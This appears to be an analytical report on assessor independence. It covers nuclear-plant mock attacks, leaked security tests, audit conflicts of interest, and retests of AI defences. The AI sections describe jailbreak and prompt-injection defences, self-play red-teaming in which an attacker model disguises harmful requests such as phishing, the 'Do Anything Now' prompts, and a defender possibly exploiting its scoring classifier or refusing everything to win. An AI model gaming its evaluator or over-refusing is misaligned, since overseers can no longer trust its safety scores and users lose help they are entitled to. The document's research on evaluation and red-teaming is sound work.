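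The NRC Office of the Inspector General watched exercises at three plants and interviewed attackers and guards. It found no sign that the guards knew the attackers' plans in advance, and no other irregularities. It judged that the trade association and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps, and that the NRC's inspection teams appeared able to detect cheating. But it concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation. In March 2006, the Wackenhut manager whose job was to keep the attackers apart from the guards moved to an operations position elsewhere in the company.

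This inquiry is good evidence against widespread, obvious cheating but weaker evidence about subtle leniency, because it covered only three plants and people who meant to hold back would probably not do so in front of an inspector general.

There is also some evidence that the industry's attackers could expose a plant's weaknesses. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes an inspection at which some or all of the attackers got into the plant's protected area in each of three exercises. They reached their targets in two of the exercises, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" the attackers. The plant's owner said it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant passed a second inspection.

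However, GAO found other ways for defenders to influence the attack. While the NRC was revising the design basis threat in 2003, the trade association objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. The NRC's threat analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the association had proposed and removed some of the weapons.

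NRC officials attributed these changes to further analysis of intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO did not show that industry pressure had caused the changes, but thought the process made it look that way. Either way, the mock attackers could use only the weapons the NRC allowed, and a fully independent team would have faced the same limit.

In 2005, Congress required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the exercises, but let the NRC decide what was necessary (U.S. Code, 2014). The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009) noted that a company that guarded a number of plants still managed the attack team. By then the NRC required the attackers' and guards' functions to be separate, and military personnel were helping its inspectors monitor the attackers. The government had responded mainly by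 watching the merged company more closely rather than splitting it up.

### The test at Y-12

Critics of the contract also pointed to Wackenhut's record elsewhere. Since January 2000, a Wackenhut subsidiary had guarded Y-12, a government complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On June 26, 2003, its guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The government's site manager became suspicious and asked the Department of Energy's inspector general for help.

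The investigators confirmed a leak. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions or their instructions to others. The inspector general concluded that the results were "tainted" and unreliable.

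This doesn't prove that the guards would have lost a fair test, because the simulations may have been too pessimistic. But the exercise was meant to gather realistic evidence about the site's defences, and the leak made that evidence useless either way.

Wackenhut's staff had also helped plan and develop the tests, so Y-12 is an example of a partial merger, in which the defender helps design the attack. The company also had money at stake. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* gives its award fees as $2.2 million for the period through July 2003, when the plant rated its work "outstanding". Test results were only one possible influence on those fees, but the inspector general recommended that officials consider the findings when setting the fees.

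The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several alleged much more serious cheating since the mid-1980s. They said that managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, that guards had disabled the laser sensors that recorded when they were "shot", and that supervisors had kept six or seven extra armed guards ready to join in.

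The investigators found this testimony credible but had no documents to support or refute it. Two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses accused of involvement denied sharing secret information. They said guards trained to protect the most vulnerable places, which tests also concentrated on, so ordinary training could look like a leak. A Wackenhut official admitted that guards on standby had taken part in earlier tests. The company said it had since begun recording where guards were at a given moment and starting exercises from those positions.

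Several contractors guarded the Oak Ridge sites over this period. If the witnesses were right, the cheating continued as the contractors changed, which suggests that the way the tests were organised was at least as much to blame as any one contractor.

The inspector general asked officials to reconsider whether one contractor should both plan the tests and defend against them, and to add safeguards against leaks. The agency responsible for Y-12 agreed with the recommendations and listed corrective actions. But another test at the site leaked in 2012. The Department of Energy had sent its own inspectors to examine the guards after a security breach that July, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

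*DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* describes how the test leaked. The government emailed it to the site's main contractor, who forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid", although it was labeled as a test key. The inspector general doubted the guards' claim that they had not meant to cheat, but could not disprove it. The government inspectors were separate from the guards they tested, but the guards still had the answers.

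### Retests of AI defences

Machine-learning researchers often invent a defence, attack it themselves and publish the result. Other researchers have attacked many of these defences again, so the two sets of results can be compared.

The early retests involved defences for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. The defences were meant to stop attackers from causing wrong labels by slightly changing a picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors had claimed that they would work even if the attacker knew everything about the classifier. The paper's attacks completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh, within the limits the inventors had set for attackers. The seven shared a weakness that made common attacks fail without making the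 classifiers much harder to fool.

Many researchers then tried to test their new defences properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 newer defences whose inventors had tried to design attacks specifically against them, and got past all 13. Knowing the danger of weak self-testing apparently did not reliably prevent it.

More recent work has found a similar gap in defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are requests designed to make a model break its rules, and prompt injections are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates close to zero, but in the retests the rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

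Nasr and colleagues blame the original testing methods. Inventors often used a fixed list of known attacks, or automated attacks that were weak and not designed for the specific defence. An inventor can see such a list while building the defence, so testing against it is close to testing what the defence already withstands. But an inventor might also use an old list because it takes little effort or because reviewers expect it, not to inflate the score.

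The samples may exaggerate how often defences fail. Researchers choose which defences to retest, and a paper about breaking one is probably easier to publish than one about failing to break it. This is less of a problem for the 2018 study because it covered a defined group of defences at one conference. Two of its nine defences did not have the shared weakness, so a defence tested by its inventor is not necessarily bad.

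### How much of the gap comes from independence?

The retesters were independent of the inventors, but they also had other advantages. Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in attacking machine-learning systems, co-wrote all three studies, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote two. The inventors could not all have been as skilled at attacking. The 2025 team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also drew on a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, which few academic groups could match when testing their own work.

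The retesters also moved second, so they could study the finished defence and adapt their attacks to it when the inventor could no longer change it. Real attackers usually have this advantage too, so the retesters' higher rates may be the better guide to danger. But the gap between the two sets of results reflects differences in skill, money and timing as well as independence.

A fairer comparison would have teams attack both their own defences and each other's. Each team would build a defence and hand over its full documentation. Once the defences were final, every team would attack its own and several others, with the same time and computing budget. An assessor would judge the results without knowing which team had sent each attack.

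Suppose the teams succeeded in 30% of attacks on their own defences and 50% of attacks on other teams' defences. Every team would have attacked in both conditions, so differences in skill, money and timing would largely cancel out. The difference of 20 percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of letting defenders supply the attacks.

That figure would still combine leniency with blind spots. To separate them, the organisers could offer half the teams a large prize for every successful attack, including attacks on their own defences. If the gap disappeared among those teams, leniency was probably the main cause. If it remained, the teams were probably missing their own mistakes, and attack sets written by outsiders would help more than stronger incentives.

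The NRC could have made a similar comparison, because Wackenhut's team attacked both plants that Wackenhut guarded and plants that it did not. A lower success rate at the plants Wackenhut guarded would not have been enough to show leniency, since its guards might have been better. The NRC would also have needed a second team, from a company that guarded no plants, to attack both groups of plants. If only Wackenhut's team had done worse at the plants Wackenhut guarded, leniency would have been the likelier explanation.

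Even then, small differences would be hard to detect. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 completed exercises in 2025, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective, so about 9% exposed a problem. Suppose the true rate was 9% at one group of plants and leniency halved it at another. After 100 exercises in each group, the NRC would expect about nine problems in the first and four or five in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

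## What financial audit learned about assessors paid by those they assess

A publicly traded company publishes yearly accounts showing what it earned, owns and owes. Its managers write these accounts and often have reasons to make the figures look good, so US federal law requires audits of them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). In security testing terms, the company is the defender and the auditor is the assessor.

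The auditor attests that the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all important respects, under the accounting rules. The auditor first tests samples of the company's records, for example by asking customers to confirm what they owe. The resulting opinion offers reasonable assurance but no guarantee, and it does not mean the company is a good investment. Auditors who seriously doubt that a company will survive the next year must say so in a "going-concern" opinion.

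Investors and lenders rely on the audit, but the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002), "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." He added that an auditor who agrees to everything could end up in jail.

### Two kinds of independence

The international board that writes ethics standards for accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind lets auditors reach a conclusion without giving in to influences that compromise their judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

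An auditor who owns shares in a client may still examine its accounts rigorously, and so have independence of mind without appearing independent. Another may have no ties to the client and appear independent, but trust its figures out of admiration for its founder. Investors cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, so most rules deal with the auditor's circumstances. As a result, they exclude some auditors who would have been fair and miss some who are biased.

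The IESBA code lists five threats to an auditor's objectivity, and one situation can create several of them.

| Threat | What could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences the auditor's judgement | The audit firm hopes to win a large consulting contract from the client |
| Self-review | The auditor does not properly evaluate earlier work by the same person or firm | The audit firm valued the client's factory and now has to check that value |
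| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position and loses objectivity | The audit firm argues the client's side in a tax dispute, then audits its tax bill |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic or trusting | The same partner has audited the client for 15 years |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | The client's finance chief threatens to hire another firm |

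If a threat is too great, accountants must remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or give up the work. They decide what is acceptable by asking what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude. But they make this judgement about themselves, so the bias that threatens the audit could also lead them to underestimate the threat.

### When auditors check their own firm's work

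A self-review threat arises when auditors have to rely on earlier judgements or work by themselves or others in their firm. Suppose a company hires its audit firm to value a factory. The firm's valuers predict strong demand for the factory's products and arrive at $100 million. The company puts that figure in its accounts, and an auditor from the same firm later has to decide whether it is reasonable.

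The auditor may use the same forecast and valuation model as the valuers, and so repeat their mistake. The auditor also starts from the figure of $100 million. IESBA warns accountants about anchoring bias, the tendency to judge later information against an initial figure, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. An auditor who finds a mistake also has to tell the client that their own firm sold it a bad valuation. Only this last problem involves loyalty or money, so self-review can mislead even auditors who are trying to be honest.

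Suppose valuers make a serious error in 10 of every 100 valuations. An outside auditor who misses a fifth of these errors would let two into the published accounts, while an auditor who shares the valuers' assumptions and misses four-fifths would let eight through. In both cases, the companies could truthfully tell investors that an auditor had checked every valuation.

Self-interest mainly makes auditors less likely to report problems they find. Reviewing their own work also makes them less likely to find problems, so better pay and heavier penalties for dishonesty do little against self-review. A more direct remedy is to have one firm value a factory and another audit the owner's accounts, although both could still make the same mistake if they relied on the same forecast.

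Not all consulting creates this threat. Florida International University gives the example of an audit firm advising a client on how to improve customer service. No figure in the accounts depends directly on that advice, so the auditors would not be checking their own firm's work. The fee could still give them a reason to keep the client happy.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company in Texas, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran some of the partnerships and profited from them. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States, audited and approved Enron's accounts.

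In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. A committee of Enron's board later found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two sets of partnerships. Andersen's auditors then had to judge Enron's accounting for deals their own firm had advised on, so the firm faced a self-review threat as well as a financial one.

In February 2001, Andersen staff met to discuss the risks of keeping Enron as a client. According to Fox News (2015), they talked about Fastow's conflicts of interest and the money he made from a partnership. They decided to keep the client, estimating that its fees could reach $100 million a year and believing that they could manage the risks. That August, Enron employee Sherron Watkins told Andersen about her serious concerns about the partnerships.

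Enron went bankrupt in December. The following year, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm gave up its US licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the firm's reputation never recovered, as The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes.

The fees do not prove that money influenced the audit. In January 2002, Antle thought there was too little information to tell, and the auditors may have misunderstood the partnerships or lacked important facts about them. But the February 2001 meeting shows that Andersen knew about Fastow's conflicts and considered future fees when it decided to keep Enron as a client. A ban on consulting would have removed only about half of Andersen's income from Enron.

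### What Congress changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars accounting firms from selling eight kinds of service to a public company while they audit it: bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management or recruitment, investment services, and legal or other expert services unrelated to the audit.

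Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, implements these bans. It allows exceptions for the first five services if it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor will not have to audit the results, so the main concern there is self-review. The bans on investment and legal services deal more with advocacy. All eight bans also reduce self-interest, because they leave the auditor with less non-audit income to protect. But auditors may still sell tax advice if the client approves it in advance, even though they later check the client's tax figures.

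Rule 2-01 also bars auditors from owning shares in a client or working for it for a fee that depends on the result. Its general test is close to independence in appearance. An accountant fails if a reasonable investor who knew the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant could not judge impartially.

To limit familiarity with the client, the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must step down after five years and stay off the audit for another five. The audit firm can remain indefinitely, so partner rotation does less to address self-review, because a new partner who finds an old mistake has to expose a colleague and perhaps the whole firm.

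The act reduces intimidation by giving control over the auditor to an audit committee, a group of directors independent of management. The committee hires the auditor, sets the fee and approves other services, so a finance chief who threatens to change firms can't do so alone. But managers still have some influence. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* describes interviews with more than 250 committee chairs in 2025. Informal discussions with managers played a meaningful role in how the chairs judged their auditors' quality and independence.

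Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision. According to the SEC (2026), it registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. It inspects the largest firms every year and publishes part of each report. Inspection can discourage auditors from giving in to any of the five threats, because someone their client did not hire may re-examine their work. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a charge on public companies and brokers, not from the audit firms it inspects.

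### US oversight in 2026

The SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members to the PCAOB's five-member board in January 2026. The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY, one of the firms the PCAOB inspects. His experience should help him understand how auditors work, but it could also make him too sympathetic to them.

The SEC (2026) also approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4%. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argued that regulators must not impose excessive burdens on businesses and said the cut did not diminish the importance of the PCAOB's mission. Part of the saving came from cutting the PCAOB chairman's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%.

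The new board then began to reconsider its rules. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that the board asked for public comment on inspections and on quality-control rules whose start the PCAOB had already delayed. One board member also wanted views on private equity investment in audit firms, which could affect auditors' independence.

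In June, the PCAOB proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality-control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Without that expert, the firms' own evaluations would create another self-review threat, although PCAOB inspectors could still find problems. In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. By October 1, the PCAOB had also revised its plans for future standards after its first public comment period on them (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

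The PCAOB took fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, but the SEC may be taking over some of its enforcement work. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) describes a new SEC group that will investigate auditors, and speculates that it could replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer. This could make enforcement faster, since the SEC's chief accountant said that audit firms try to "slow roll" PCAOB cases because the law keeps them confidential until they end. The smaller budget and the proposed changes to quality control therefore suggest lighter routine supervision more than weaker punishment.

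### An experiment with who pays

None of these US reforms stopped companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of that change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996. They hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in waste water and chimney smoke.

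The system had safeguards on paper. The state regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate for a false report, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees, or $480, for an audit. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably reported readings they had never taken.

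Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to study all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar pool for AI assessors in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025).
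3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

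Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. In the back-checks, 59% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, but the auditors had reported only 7% above it. The auditors placed 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the back-checks. This cluster just below the limit suggests that auditors were inventing figures that would not attract attention.

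The combined results for all pollutants show how much the new system improved the reports. The bottom row of the table gives the auditors' approximate sensitivity, assuming they never reported a violation that had not occurred.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit in back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit in audit reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Implied share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

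False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors reported twice the violation rate at plants under the new rules as at the others, even though the true rate was slightly lower, so anyone comparing only the audit reports would have judged the plants with less honest auditors to be more compliant.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the scheme. The improvement was still incomplete. Under the new rules, 39% of audit readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

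About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and among the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It rarely threatened to close plants slightly above a limit, but often threatened closure or cut off electricity when a reading was more than ten times the limit. More honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to clean up. The size of the average reduction is less certain, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

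The experiment tested the four measures as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and continued to invent readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors get work. Random assignment would not have helped much if the fee had been too low to pay for measurements.

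Some evidence suggests that pay for accuracy had its own effect. When it began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But no randomly chosen group received only that change, so something else could have caused part of the rise. The evidence for an effect of the central pool alone is even weaker, because the pool was introduced with random assignment, back-checks and a fee almost twice the usual price.

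The package would also be harder to use in financial audit, because nobody can check a factory's sales forecast as quickly as a college can re-measure a plant's waste water ten days later. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### Do consulting fees make auditors lenient?

Some US research seems to point the other way. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between going-concern opinions and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. Companies dislike these opinions because they can frighten lenders, so auditors who wanted to please their clients would issue fewer of them.

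*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no link between non-audit fees and going-concern opinions among manufacturers in financial difficulty. Companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, the opposite of what one would expect if higher fees bought leniency.

A common explanation is that auditors fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than they fear losing a client. Andersen's collapse showed how much a firm can lose, but also that this fear does not always prevent a bad audit.

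The lack of a link could also be due to how researchers measured audit quality. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that measures such as going-concern opinions may lack the power to detect a real effect. An auditor might refuse to hide the risk of bankruptcy but give in over the value of a factory. Researchers who examined earnings instead found that companies buying more non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, a possible sign that managers had adjusted the figures. But they did not find this pattern for other earnings targets, so the evidence on earnings is mixed too.

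Studies of total consulting fees also provide little evidence about self-review, because they combine services that affect the accounts, such as valuations, with services that do not, such as advice on customer service. If only a few services impair audits, their effect could go undetected in the total.

A larger limitation is that all the companies in these studies chose and paid their own auditors. The studies compare clients that paid more with clients that paid less, so they cannot show what would happen if someone else chose and paid the auditor. The findings of DeFond and colleagues therefore weaken the claim that consulting fees generally buy favourable going-concern opinions, but they do not contradict the results from Gujarat.

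Consulting can also make an auditor look less independent without affecting its judgement. Raghunandan, one of DeFond's co-authors, told FIU that perceptions of non-audit fees can influence how shareholders vote on keeping an auditor.

### Does rotation lose too much knowledge?

Some reformers wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, not just the partners in charge. Three former SEC chairmen supported this in testimony before Congress, as Duflo and colleagues note, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not include it.

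The main objection is that a new firm has to learn how the client works, and may miss problems while it learns. A large bank might have thousands of contracts and many subsidiaries, and its managers could take advantage of an auditor who did not yet understand the business. The audit committee chairs the PCAOB interviewed also considered continuity in the audit team important for quality. But they were judging auditors they had helped to hire, and continuity also makes their own work easier.

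This is a good argument against changing auditors too often, but it does not justify letting companies choose and pay them. Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three years at the same plant, yet false reports were common. The plant chose the next firm, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency.

Duflo and colleagues accept that financial auditors may need assignments longer than a year because of the effort needed to learn a client's books. An outside body could assign an audit firm to a bank for several years, pay it from a central pool, and prevent the bank from dismissing it early. The firm would have time to learn the business without needing to please the bank to keep the assignment. The familiarity threat would still grow over the years, and someone would still have to check the firm's work.

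## How closed-loop training joins attacker, defender and evaluator

In closed-loop training, an attacker model and a defender model learn from each other's outputs while an evaluator model scores the results. In some versions the evaluator learns as well. AI developers can thus merge the roles much further than a company and its auditor do, since those remain separate organisations even when one pays the other.

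These methods use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model produces many answers, and an evaluator gives each one a score called the reward. The training software then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### One model in two roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single language model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, is a form of self-play. A round has four steps:

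1. The model receives a simple request and instructions to act as the attacker. Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. It rewrites the request. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, while a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
3. The same model, now with the defender's instructions, answers the rewritten request.
4. A separate classifier called WildGuard decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. The training software turns these labels into rewards for both roles and updates the shared weights.

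Suppose the simple request is to write a phishing message. The attacker might ask for a realistic example for a staff training course. If the defender writes a usable message and WildGuard labels it harmful, the attacker gains a reward and the defender loses the same amount. If the answer is harmless, the defender gains and the attacker loses.

The defender gets a second reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and a penalty for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is again the reverse, so it also gains by tricking the defender into refusing a harmless request. Without the penalty for refusing harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also gets a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, and both roles get one for using the required format.

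The model reasons privately before each move. The defender does not receive the attacker's reasoning, and WildGuard receives neither side's. The two roles therefore work from different information even though they share the same weights.

### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues describe the game with this objective:

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(y_A, y_D)]

Here π_A and π_D are the attacker's and defender's strategies, y_A is the request, y_D is the answer, and E means the average. The reward model's score, r, runs from −1 to 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe one scores zero or more. The attacker tries to minimize the average score, and the defender tries to maximize it.

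In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible request. If one request always produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and force the average down to −1. The defender could then raise the average to at least zero by refusing everything. One of the players could always do better, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

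"Safe" in this proof means only that the reward model gives the answer a score of zero or more, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the classifier recognises unsafe answers. If WildGuard failed to recognise phishing messages written as poems, for example, the defender could write them and still satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the game in the proof doesn't include the rewards for format and faithful rewriting that they use in training. They treat these as limits on which strategies the players may use.

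*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out another gap in the guarantee, which covers only the average score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the attacker never sends a certain request at equilibrium, and the defender would answer it excellently nine times out of ten and harmfully once. If an excellent answer scores 1 and a harmful one scores −1, the average would be 0.8, well above zero.

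Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every request, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out the occasional harmful answer. But they say finding such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models. Their method also still relies on a classifier to determine what is harmful.

### Who scored Self-RedTeam?

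Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen and Llama families. They also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than that attacker's. The attacker facing the fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% under self-play.

Self-play reduced attack success rates by up to 95%, but the largest reductions were mostly on undisguised requests, which rarely succeeded even before training. On one such test, the rate for a Llama model fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests from the WildJailbreak collection, the same model's rate fell 68%, from 67.5% to 21.4%. WildJailbreak also supplied the simple requests used in training.

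WildGuard scored both the training answers and some of these tests, so the model could have learned to exploit WildGuard's mistakes instead of becoming safer. Liu and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this.

Another version, trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, did better than the original on 8 of 11 safety measures. If the original had mainly learned to exploit WildGuard, changing the training classifier should have made the WildGuard scores worse. Separate judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, also scored tests in which attackers adapted to the defender, and attack success fell by an average of 31.3%.

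The third reason is weaker. Liu and colleagues say four of their benchmarks use predefined labels instead of a classifier. Such labels can show whether a request is harmful, but each new answer still has to be judged, and the appendix describes sending answers to a harmfulness or refusal classifier.

Results from two other teams provide a better check. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested a released Self-RedTeam model in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, using GPT-4o as the judge. Wen and colleagues did the same with Qwen3Guard as the judge. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B before and after self-play.

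| Test | Original paper | GPT-4o as judge | Qwen3Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 22.0% | 36.5% → 25.5% |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 36.3% → 23.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 70.1% → 44.2% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 32.7% → 32.3% |

On the first three tests, all the teams found that self-play reduced attack success by 30% to 47%. This is good evidence that most of the improvement was real. But the other teams found almost no improvement on DAN, a set of "Do Anything Now" prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. The choice of judge may not be the only reason for this difference, because the released model may differ from the one in the final paper and the teams used different test settings.

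### Training the evaluator as well

Self-RedTeam keeps its evaluator, WildGuard, fixed during training. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train the evaluator as well. They start with three copies of the same Qwen3 model and train them in a repeating cycle of 200 steps for the attacker, 50 for the defender and 50 for the evaluator. They tried this with models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

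The attacker starts with 200 harmful requests and nine techniques for disguising them. The defender and two outside models, from the Llama and GLM families, answer each disguised request, and the evaluator classifies the answers. In simplified form, the attacker's reward is

R = Σ w_i·R_i + R_sem − P_div

For each model i that answers, R_i is the reward based on the evaluator's verdict and w_i is the weight given to that model. R_sem is a bonus the attacker receives when another language model agrees that the disguised request keeps its original meaning. P_div is a penalty for attacks that resemble earlier successful ones. Including outside models rewards the attacker for finding attacks that work widely, not just against one defender.

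The defender has a simpler reward. It receives −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a plain refusal, and +1 for a safe and helpful answer. If someone asked for a phishing message, the defender would score 0 for refusing and +1 for explaining how to recognise one.

The evaluator learns to assign these three labels. Other safety models vote on whether each answer is safe, and further models separate refusals from useful guidance. Their combined outputs become the evaluator's training labels. The loop is not fully closed, because these labels come from models it doesn't train.

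This also means the evaluator isn't rewarded for favoring the attacker or the defender, whereas an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to favor that client. But the evaluator starts as a copy of the model whose answers it judges, so the two may share errors. It also learns only from requests and answers that come up in the loop.

### How well TriPlay-RL worked

After 16 rounds, the 14B attacker's success rate rose from 21.84% to 67.75% against Qwen3-8B, from 13% to 32% against a DeepSeek model, and from 60% to 90% against a Llama-based model from Nvidia. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged these tests and was not part of the training loop, so the results are fairly strong evidence that the attacker improved.

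The evidence for the defender is harder to interpret because Tan and colleagues do not name the judge used in its tests. After ten rounds, the attack success rate against the 14B defender had fallen from 13.9% to 4.4% on the AIR-Bench benchmark and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. If the trained evaluator judged these tests, the results would partly show how well the defender had learned to get good scores from it.

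The defender kept most of its ability in mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. Tan and colleagues did not test how often it refused harmless requests, although its training began with only harmful ones. Attacks would also rarely succeed against a defender that had become too cautious.

The evaluator improved at all three sizes:

| Model size | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
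|---|---|---|
| 4B | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8B | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14B | 97.0% | 98.2% |

Even after training, the 4B evaluator was wrong about 44 of every 100 answers. Tan and colleagues do not explain why the untrained 14B model was so much more accurate than the 8B one.

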